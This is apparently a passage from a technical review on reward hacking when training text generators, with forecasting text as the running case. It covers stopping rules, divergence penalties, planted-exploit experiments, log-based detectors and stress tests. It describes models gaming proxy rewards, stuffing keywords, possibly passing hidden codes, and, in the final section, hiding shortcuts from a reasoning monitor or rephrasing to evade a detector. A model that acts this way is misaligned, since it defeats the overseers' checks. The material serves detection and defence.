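Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why true reward often rises and then falls in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which for a text generator is the probability of each text for each input. Average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function has a direction in which the average rises fastest. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, because no probability can go below zero.

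With one input and three possible texts, the possible probability distributions over the texts form a triangle. Suppose text A is useless and has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0. Text B is an accurate report with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.8. Text C is stuffed with keywords but still has some value, so its true reward is 0.7 and its proxy reward is 1. In the plane of the triangle, the directions of the two rewards differ by about 28°.

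| Stage | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| A has disappeared | 0% | 44% | 56% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

At first, optimising the proxy mostly removes A, which improves both rewards. Once A is gone, the path reaches the edge of the triangle and must turn. After that, raising the proxy requires replacing B with C, which lowers the true reward. At the turn, the proxy's rate of increase drops from 0.75 to 0.14 per unit of distance.

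That slowdown is the basis of the stopping rule. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. With θ = 30°, the threshold in the example is half of 0.75, so training stops at the turn with a true reward of 0.83. A builder who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10° would set the threshold at 0.13 and carry on to 0.70. (Anyone implementing the rule should follow the paper's theorem, because the inequality in its pseudocode points the wrong way.)

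Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and random decision problems, not on language models. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their runs without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

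It also assumes a trustworthy bound on the angle and knowledge of the distance between successive policies, which depends on the probability of every possible text. A builder of a text generator has neither. A plot of average reward against measured KL divergence is a rough substitute without the original guarantee, and a sharp flattening in it would be a reason to have people read the texts.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare texts

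The correlated-proxies definition of Laidlaw and colleagues says nothing about texts that the base policy hardly ever writes, and it leads to a restraint aimed at those texts. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's own texts. The researchers prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation there. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the trained generator's texts, minus 1. The bound suggests a penalty on √χ², with a weight proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty.

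The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A text that has become 1,000 times as probable counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared average, so the chi-squared penalty is much better at restraining a generator that takes up rare, strange texts. The chi-squared penalty protects less against a phrase that was already common. If the untrained generator used the stock sentence in 20% of its texts, the ratio for that sentence could not exceed 5.

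Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, Pythia-1.4B. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Over five runs each, the median true reward was:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty, best strength | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty, best strength | 16.94 |

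Each penalty prevented the collapse, but neither improved much on the starting model. The stronger argument for chi-squared is that it was more reliable. It beat the starting model at five of the nine strengths Laidlaw and colleagues tried, compared with two for the KL penalty. In every chi-squared run, a separate judge model preferred the trained model to the starting model in 52–54% of comparisons. With the KL penalty, the range was 12–54%, because one run had hacked the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strengths using the true reward, which a builder usually can't do.

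In their four other environments, including a simulated insulin pump, a penalty on single actions often failed because small changes added up over many steps. That problem doesn't arise for a generator that writes one text per input, but long texts can make χ² hard to estimate. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the whole text becomes about 17,000 times as probable, so a handful of texts can dominate the estimate.

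### Training against the worst plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but drop the assumption that there is one proxy worth following. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy on the reference policy, find the one under which the current generator does worst, and train the generator to do as well as possible under that. The worst case has an exact formula. In the same units as before, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

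ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the gain in proxy reward. The table compares this with Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for g = 1 and ρ = 0.6.

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Worst-case formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.79 |

Every row has the same proxy gain, but the guarantee disappears once the generator drifts much further than that gain requires. The second formula is tighter because it subtracts g² from χ², so it counts only the drift that the proxy gain doesn't account for.

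Liu and colleagues repeated the language-model test with reward models of the same sizes. True reward was 15.97 for the starting model, 16.12 with an ensemble of reward models, 16.32 with their method and 16.51 with the chi-squared penalty. Under the worst reward consistent with ρ, where 0 is the starting model's level, their method scored −0.10 and the chi-squared penalty −1.84. Their method therefore had a slightly lower true reward than the chi-squared penalty but a much better worst case, although it was trained on that worst-case measure.

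The method can be sensitive to ρ. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, the reference policy scored 5.96. Training with ρ = 0.4 gave 8.24, but ρ = 0.1 gave 0.13 and ρ = 0.9 gave 0.37. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known, but the best values in their insulin task were 0.8 and 0.9.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. TeR-TSF's reward is such a sum, so the worst-case weights would show the builder which score is most exposed, but they wouldn't cover truth or readability, which r1 and r2 don't include. In a traffic simulation, this version's worst case was better when the evaluation used the features it had trained on (0.20 against −0.06), but worse when it used the true reward's features (−0.12 against −0.06). Liu and colleagues didn't run this version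 on a language model.

#### Estimating the correlation

Both methods need ρ, which Liu and colleagues suggest estimating by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's outputs, then computing the ordinary correlation between the true and proxy rewards, with a confidence interval. For a text generator, people would rate some drafts produced before optimisation. A correlation of 0.4 from 100 drafts has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.55, and 400 drafts narrow that to 0.31 to 0.48. Using the lower end of the interval as ρ is the cautious choice.

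Before correlating the ratings with the rewards, the builder should subtract each input's average from both. Forecast errors differ far more between the Climate and Traffic series than between two texts about the same week, and the generator doesn't control which series it gets. Without the subtraction, a high correlation might show only that people like texts about predictable series.

### Choosing a restraint

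A builder who can measure only r1 and r2 has no way to tell when the texts start to get worse. It is then sensible to apply little optimisation pressure by using two candidates per input, few rounds and the original generator as the reference. Extra candidates increase the pressure faster than extra rounds do, so they should be cut first. TeR-TSF already uses two candidates, the minimum for DPO, so only the rounds can be reduced. Forecast error on validation data can set an upper limit on the number of rounds.

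If people can rate a few hundred drafts once, before training, the ratings are best used to estimate ρ. If ρ is clearly positive, a chi-squared penalty is justified, or a KL penalty if the estimates of χ² are too noisy. If the interval for ρ includes zero, none of the guarantees applies, and the reward needs to be fixed before training.

The builder can stop early without relying on Karwowski and colleagues' assumptions by saving the generator after every round, having people rate texts from each version and keeping the best version. This also takes fewer runs than tuning a penalty, because one run of five rounds yields five versions to compare, while testing five values of β requires five runs. However, with 100 rated texts per version and ratings that vary by about one point, chance alone could explain a difference of up to 0.3 points between versions. A stronger penalty is worth the extra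 runs mainly when the ratings fall sharply from one round to the next, since smaller steps may then reach a better version in between.

The ratings may also fall after the first round, as one would expect from Wahi's example of a flaw in the most common output. In that case the best version to keep is the untrained generator, and only a different reward will improve on it.

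## Testing for exploitation during training and in the finished system

Rating saved versions of the generator can reveal that the texts got worse, but not which exploit caused it. People can read only a small share of the output, while programs can check all of it. It is hard to measure how well these programs detect exploits in ordinary training, because nobody knows when an exploit began. Researchers can test the programs by deliberately planting an exploit, so that they know when it began.

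### A training run with a planted exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment for this purpose, called CHERRL. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). A judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge checked the answer for one planted feature, and the reward was

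J_total = J_clean + 0.5 · b

Here J_clean is the ordinary judge's score, and b is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each run used one feature, which was either certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed layout. In the word runs, answers earned the bonus for "empower" and similar phrases on VerInstruct, and for closings such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench.

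The word bonus resembles the keyword score, r2, because both add credit for vocabulary to another score. However, the bonus is added only once per answer, and J_clean is a judgement of the answer itself, while the prediction-error reward, r1, depends on a forecast.

CHERRL tracks two signals at each training step t. The reward gap, G(t), is the average difference between J_total and J_clean. The shortcut prevalence, M(t), is the percentage of high-scoring answers (those with a total of at least 0.99) that contain the planted feature, which a program finds by matching fixed patterns. The start of hacking, or onset, follows from these signals:

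1. Average each signal over five neighbouring steps to reduce noise.
2. Combine three thresholds for G (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for M (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 pairs.
3. For each pair, find the earliest step at which both signals reach their thresholds.
4. Take the most common of these 12 steps as the onset, or the earlier one if there is a tie. The earliest and latest of the 12 form an interval around it.

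By this rule, hacking of the word bonus began at step 116 on VerInstruct (interval 115–161) and at step 91 on HealthBench (interval 91–95). Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature, all except blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench.

The rule measures how far the shortcut has spread, not whether the answers have got worse. Because the bonus is 0.5 or nothing, G is half the share of answers that earn it, so the thresholds for G correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers. M adds less than it seems to, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while one without it needs 0.99. The high-scoring group therefore contains a disproportionate number of shortcuts. Neither signal shows whether J_clean has stopped rising, which is a condition of Wang and colleagues' own definition of reward hacking.

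In a system like TeR-TSF, the first signal takes no extra work to collect, because the program that computes r2 already counts the keywords. The equivalent of G is w2 · r2, compared with its value for the untrained generator. For M, the builder can track the share of winning texts that contain a given stock phrase. There is no equivalent of J_clean, so only human ratings can show whether the texts got worse. TeR-TSF's four rounds also give too few points for a curve, so the builder would need to save the generator several times within each round.

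#### Which shortcuts a model finds first

The six onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues relate each onset to the feature's odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. Within each dataset, features with a higher ratio had earlier onsets. On VerInstruct, for example, the listed words had a ratio of 1.09 and an onset at step 116, the layout had a ratio of 0.86 and an onset at step 301, and self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and an onset at step 478.

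A builder could compute the same ratio for each keyword before training. If 30% of the drafts with better forecasts contain "trend" and 20% of the others do, the ratio is (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8) = 1.7, and "trend" would be worth watching early on. With only three onsets per dataset, the ratio can help decide which words to check first, but it can't reliably predict which ones will spread.

Words are also easy to produce. When Wang and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words in all 300 trials but the layout in only 66%. In the layout run, the shortcut took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Reducing the weight of a keyword score may therefore do little to slow an exploit that has already started.

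#### What the word bonus cost

The table compares models trained with and without the word bonus. IFBench measures instruction following, and Arena-Hard is a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

| Model | IFBench after VerInstruct training | Arena-Hard after VerInstruct training | HealthBench after HealthBench training | Arena-Hard after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
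| Qwen3-4B before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Trained with the word bonus | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |

On IFBench, the bonus turned a small improvement into a clear decline. Arena-Hard scores did not fall comparably, and after VerInstruct training the model with the bonus scored a point higher than the one without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model that compares answers on Arena-Hard shares some of the planted preferences. A language model used as the only judge of generated market reports could miss keyword stuffing for the same reason, since stuffed reports sound professional.

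In the HealthBench column, the model trained with the bonus beat the untrained model by 1.6 points, so a comparison of before and after would have looked like success. Only a comparison with the run without the bonus shows that training could have gained 4.6 points. For TeR-TSF, the matching control is the generator trained on r1 alone. Su and colleagues trained one and compared its forecasts with the full system's, but not its texts.

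### Finding the start of an exploit in the logs

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could find these onsets without access to the clean score or the planted feature. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model with tools for reading training logs, counting patterns and running short programs. The logs contain only the step number, the request, the answer, the total score and the judge's criteria.

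RHDA compares early and late answers, picks a pattern that has become more common, measures it at several steps in between, and then closely examines the stretch where it rises. The table compares RHDA with a general coding agent that had the same logs, and with a monitor that judged sampled outputs one step at a time. All three used the language model Qwen3.5-plus.

| Run | Onset and interval | RHDA | Coding agent | Step-by-step monitor |
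|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |

The step-by-step monitor missed three of the six runs, including one of the two word runs. It missed the same three when it was also given the total score. A single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal. The exploit becomes visible only when the phrase turns up in far more answers than before, and the monitor never compared steps.

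The comparison puts the monitor at some disadvantage, because it was given three answers at each of 16 steps and used about 0.1 million tokens per run, while RHDA used 1.7 million. If 20% of answers contain a shortcut, three random answers will all be free of it about half of the time. But the coding agent, which could also compare steps, found hacking in every run, so RHDA's advantage probably comes from comparing steps as well as from its larger budget. Even RHDA costs only about five cents per run.

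All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often RHDA raises false alarms. Its descriptions of the exploit were also less reliable than its timing. On HealthBench, it labelled the word exploit "length inflation", although it cited the "feel free" pattern as evidence. A person should therefore read the examples behind an alert before changing the reward.

The case studies include a mistake that people could easily make too. In an early trial with a different language model, the agent mostly compared the first checkpoint with the last. It correctly concluded that hacking had occurred, but placed the onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of around step 116.

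For a text generator, a short program can do much of this work by computing, for every saved version, the share of texts that contain each word, then sorting the words by how much that share has grown. Listed keywords will rank high because they increase the reward. Unlisted words with no obvious link to the series, such as "notable", are more interesting because they could belong to a private code.

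### A cheaper detector and its limits

Using a language model to read every text can be expensive when the generator writes millions of them. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network of 14 million parameters to help detect reward hacking in records of AI agents working on computer tasks. In some of these records, the agent had exploited a flaw in how the task was scored. The network turns each record into a list of 128 numbers, placing records with similar labels close together. A simple linear classifier then uses these numbers to estimate whether the record contains a hack.

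The classifier caught 83% of the hacks at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean records. A large language model used as a judge caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that the classifier costs one ten-thousandth as much per record as the judge.

But its accuracy depended on the agents' written reasoning. With that text removed, the share of hacks caught fell from 83% to 9%. A new network trained without the reasoning caught 23%. A forecasting text usually comes with no explanation of the generator's word choices, so the lower figures may be the better guide. The agents had also been told to hack, so these hacks didn't arise from training on a flawed reward. The method needs thousands of labelled examples, which nobody has published for forecasting text.

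Even a detector with the higher accuracy would be unreliable for judging single texts while an exploit is rare. If 2% of texts exploit the reward, only about a quarter of the texts it flags would be real cases. The share of texts flagged is more useful because it would rise as the exploit spread, from about 7% when 2% of texts exploit the reward to 52% when 60% do.

### Whether forecasters use the content of their text

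These detectors check the text for changes. Testing r1 also requires knowing whether the forecaster responds to what the text says, and evidence from other systems is mixed on whether forecasters do.

Sridhar and colleagues found that the text had almost no effect in three Time-MMD forecasters. Their audit used five substitutes for the text: no text, the same short sentence for every date, text from another date, text from another domain, and a sentence listing the true future values. The largest change in average error was 0.16%.

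Yet two of the three forecasters had seemed to benefit from text, with errors 1.9% and 7.5% higher when the text branch was off. Turning off the text branch also removed a column in the dataset that contains a language model's numerical forecast. In the forecaster with the 7.5% increase, this column makes up half of the output. In the other, removing only the column raised the error by 1.5%, most of the 1.9% increase. A comparison with and without text can therefore credit the text with the effect of another input that is removed at the same time.

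The prompt for TeR-TSF's generator includes the past values and their mean and variance, so the generated text can also pass on numerical information. A useful control is a description written by a simple program, such as "Mean 3.25, highest value in week 5, last value below the mean." If this description lowers the forecast error as much as the generated text does, the language model has added nothing to the forecast that a template couldn't.

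The audit found no effect from including the true future values in the text, but this is weak evidence because the text encoders may not represent digits as quantities. Sridhar and colleagues suggest trying a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" instead. They also retrained two of the forecasters on each kind of substitute text. This tests whether those models can learn anything from the original text, but not how a model already trained on that text would react if it were replaced.

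*Fidel-TS* (2025) reports the opposite result for a forecaster called FIATS, on a benchmark designed so that its text closely matches the data. Removing the text or replacing it with text from random dates clearly raised the error on every dataset and forecast length. Random text gave about the same error as no text, and sometimes a higher one. Both the model and the data differ from those in the audit, so the comparison doesn't show which of them explains the different result.

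A forecaster can also react too strongly to text. In *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added real sentences from other tasks to the text given to language models that wrote forecasts directly. The error rose by about 20% with a plain prompt and 29% when the model reasoned in steps. It rose by only about 2% with their own system, LAFP, in which a numerical model produces the candidate forecasts and the language model only helps to choose among them. Misleading text therefore can't push the forecast outside that set.

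These studies don't establish how TeR-TSF's forecaster would behave. In its published results, replacing the original text with text from the untrained generator raised the average error by about a quarter, a much larger change than any in the audit. The forecaster's predictions therefore probably depend on the text, at least in Climate, where most of the rise occurred. But the replacement changed the whole style of the text, so the comparison doesn't show whether it matters which text is paired with which week.

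### A test procedure

The table gives each test's expected result if one explanation accounts for the whole system. Real systems will usually show a mixture. "Error" means forecast error on data not used in training.

| Test | Text is accurate and useful | Keywords inserted for credit | Private code | Forecaster ignores text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log r1 and r2 separately | r1 improves on new data | r2 rises, r1 stays flat or falls | r1 improves mostly on winning texts, or on new data too if the code carries a forecast | r1 differs between candidates only by tiny amounts |
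| Swap texts between series or distant dates | Error rises | Little change | Error rises if the code carries a forecast | No change |
| Give every input the bare keyword list | Error rises | Little change in error, maximum r2 if each word counts once | Error changes if the code responds to the list | No change |
| Delete the listed words | Error may rise | Little change in error, r2 falls to 0 | Error changes if the code uses those words | No change |
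| Replace words with synonyms | Little change | Little change in error, r2 falls | Forecast changes though the meaning doesn't | No change |
| Count synonyms withheld from the reward | They rise along with the keywords | They stay flat or fall | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Use a forecaster that never trained on the generator's texts | Benefit remains | No benefit | Benefit disappears | A different forecaster may still benefit |
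| Have people check claims against the data | Most claims are true | More false or empty claims | Some words don't fit the data | No clear prediction |

#### Swapping and replacing texts

The swap test needs no new training. The builder pairs each stretch of data with the text written for another, leaves the past values unchanged and measures the error again. The two texts should come from distant dates or different series. Sridhar and colleagues found that a text encoder represents texts from consecutive dates in Time-MMD almost identically, so swapping neighbouring texts would change the error little even if the forecaster used the text.

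If swapping the texts raises the error, the forecaster uses something specific to each text. This doesn't show that a reader would get the same information from the text, because swapping would also raise the error if each text carried the generator's own forecast in a private code.

The builder must also allow for chance. The test part of the Energy series has about 296 weeks, but consecutive 12-week forecasts share 11 of their 12 target weeks, so there are only about 24 non-overlapping stretches. If the effect of the swap varies between stretches with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average is about 0.01, so a rise of less than about 0.02 could easily be chance.

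Replacing every generated text with the same bare keyword list removes all information about the individual series from the text. If the error hardly changes, the forecaster was getting little from the generated texts beyond their general vocabulary. If the error rises, the cause may only be that the forecaster had never processed a bare list before. Repeating the test with one typical generated report for every input helps to check this, because the report's style is familiar but it is equally uninformative about the other series.

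Deleting keywords needs a similar comparison. If a 100-word text contains six keywords, the builder should delete those six from one copy and six other words, picked at random, from another. In TeR-TSF, either deletion changes the averaged word vector. If both raise the error equally, the keywords matter no more to the forecast than other words. They could still be useful to a reader, since a word can describe the past accurately without improving the forecast.

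#### Stress tests with synonyms

Another approach is to change the wording while keeping the meaning, then check whether the score moves. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) develop this kind of test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The weakness of r2 follows from its formula. With a list of 20 keywords, changing "reached a peak" to "reached a high point" lowers the score by 0.05, although the meaning is the same.

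For r1, the test can expose a code. In the earlier example, the forecaster learned to predict 0.40 higher for "notable" and 0.40 lower for "marked". Swapping these words would change the forecast by 0.80 without changing the sentence's meaning to a person. The builder can use the word counts in the training logs to choose which pairs to try. Some change in the forecast is normal because synonyms have slightly different word vectors, so the builder should compare it with the change from other harmless substitutions.

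Stress tests can also show how many of DPO's training pairs depend on wording. The builder rewrites both texts in each pair several times, checks that their claims are unchanged, and scores them again. If the originally rejected text scores higher after 40% of the rewrites, many of the preferences that train the generator are about phrasing.

Synonyms can also test the generator. Before training, the builder draws up a second list of words, such as "high point", "low", "swing" and "upturn", and keeps them out of the reward. Suppose training raises the number of rewarded keywords per text from 2 to 6, while the number of withheld synonyms falls from 2 to 1. The generator has then learned to use the rewarded words more than it has learned to describe the series. Some of the change may be harmless, since replacing "high point" with "peak" doesn't change the meaning. If both counts rise, the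 texts contain more description, but that description can still be false.

Shuffling the words within each text, a common test, doesn't work for TeR-TSF. Its forecaster ignores word order, so the error would stay the same whether or not the forecaster uses the words. If a forecaster does process word order, a rise in error after shuffling would be evidence that it uses the text.

#### Training a fresh forecaster

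To find out whether the error fell because of the text or because of the forecaster's earlier training on it, the builder can train a new forecaster from scratch on one ordinary draft per input, with no selection by outcome. The new forecaster would not learn a code that depends on hindsight. In the "notable" example, the original forecaster's error at test time was 1.16, but a new one would learn that neither word predicts anything, and the error would return to about 1.

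This test would not detect a code that carries the generator's own forecast, because the code's words do predict the outcome and a fresh forecaster can learn to use them. The builder therefore also needs a forecaster that has never trained on the generator's texts and can use only their ordinary English meaning.

A general language model that forecasts from the numbers and the text could fill this role. The LAFP experiment found that irrelevant sentences easily disrupt such models, so the builder should compare the model's error when given the right texts with its error when given swapped texts, rather than no text. If the right texts greatly help the original forecaster but not several language models, a private code is a likely explanation.

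#### Checking claims by hand

None of these tests checks whether the text is true, so people have to compare its claims with the data. CHERRL is a good model for organising this. Five of its researchers practised on separate examples, then labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset. They saw the answers in random order, without the training step or the reward. All five gave the same label to 71% of the answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

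They were judging only whether the shortcut was visible. For a forecasting text, the raters would mark each claim as true, false or impossible to check, using the past values and any source text. The drafts should come from the untrained generator, the generator trained on r1 alone and the one trained on the full reward. The number of claims matters as well as the share that are true, because a generator can avoid errors by making very few claims.

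Small samples will miss moderate damage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 20% to 30%, the builder needs about 290 claims from each version, and more if several come from the same text. To test whether the text is useful, the builder could also ask people to predict whether the series will rise or fall, giving them the text for some weeks but not for others.

### What TeR-TSF's evidence can support

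Su and colleagues' main evidence is their table of forecast errors. The full system had lower errors than the version trained on r1 alone in all eight domains, which would be unlikely if the keyword score had no effect and the domains varied independently. The forecasts therefore probably improved, but the table lacks several controls needed to show that better text was the cause.

Some of the gain may come from extra training of the forecaster, which is trained again in every round. The paper doesn't include a forecaster trained for the same number of rounds on unchanged text. This could matter a good deal, since about two thirds of the gain in Ram and colleagues' system came from training the forecaster. The table also has no generator trained on r2 alone. If that generator's text lowered the error as much as the full system's, little of the gain would come from selecting texts by their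 forecasts.

The comparison with other systems is also inconclusive. TeR-TSF's average error is 0.631, compared with 0.638 for MCD-TSF, an earlier system from the same group that limits the influence of text, but MCD-TSF has the lower error in Agriculture, Energy and Social Good. Su and colleagues write that TeR-TSF comes first or second in every domain, but in Social Good its squared error ranks fourth of five.

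The vocabulary plot is much weaker evidence, because it shows a rise in the words the reward counts, and keyword stuffing alone would produce that rise. Stronger evidence would be counts of synonyms withheld from the reward, or a check of whether the series described as seasonal were seasonal.

In both worked examples, TeR-TSF's forecast follows the true values more closely than the forecast based on the original text, but the researchers don't compare the highlighted phrases with the data. Two examples also can't show what is typical, particularly when the researchers don't say how they chose them.

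Su and colleagues chose the number of rounds using test errors on the Energy domain, even though the data included a separate validation portion. This probably had little effect on the overall result. If all five settings were equally good and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest of the five errors would be about 0.012 too low on average. The other seven domains played no part in the choice, so the average across all eight would be only about 0.0015 too low.

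Together, the published results support a claim about forecasts more than a claim about text. Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. A researcher with the trained models could swap texts, use one text for every input, delete keywords and substitute synonyms without further training. Checking a few hundred claims by hand would take longer, but it is the only one of these tests that directly measures whether the claims are accurate.

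### When a test becomes part of the reward

Subtracting a working detector's score from the reward makes the detector another proxy, so training favours texts that avoid detection as well as texts without the exploit. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

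The same could happen with a penalty for a stock sentence. The generator might rephrase the sentence until the detector no longer matched it, and the exploit would seem to disappear from the logs. Choosing the saved version with the fewest flags also favours versions that evade the detector, though much less than training on the flags does.

Some penalties are still worth adding, like those that stopped most of the repetition in the Summary Loop. But a builder who adds one needs other tests to judge the result. For example, if a word from the withheld list enters the reward, its count no longer shows whether the generator's vocabulary has improved in general, so the builder has to replace it with a word that training has never rewarded.
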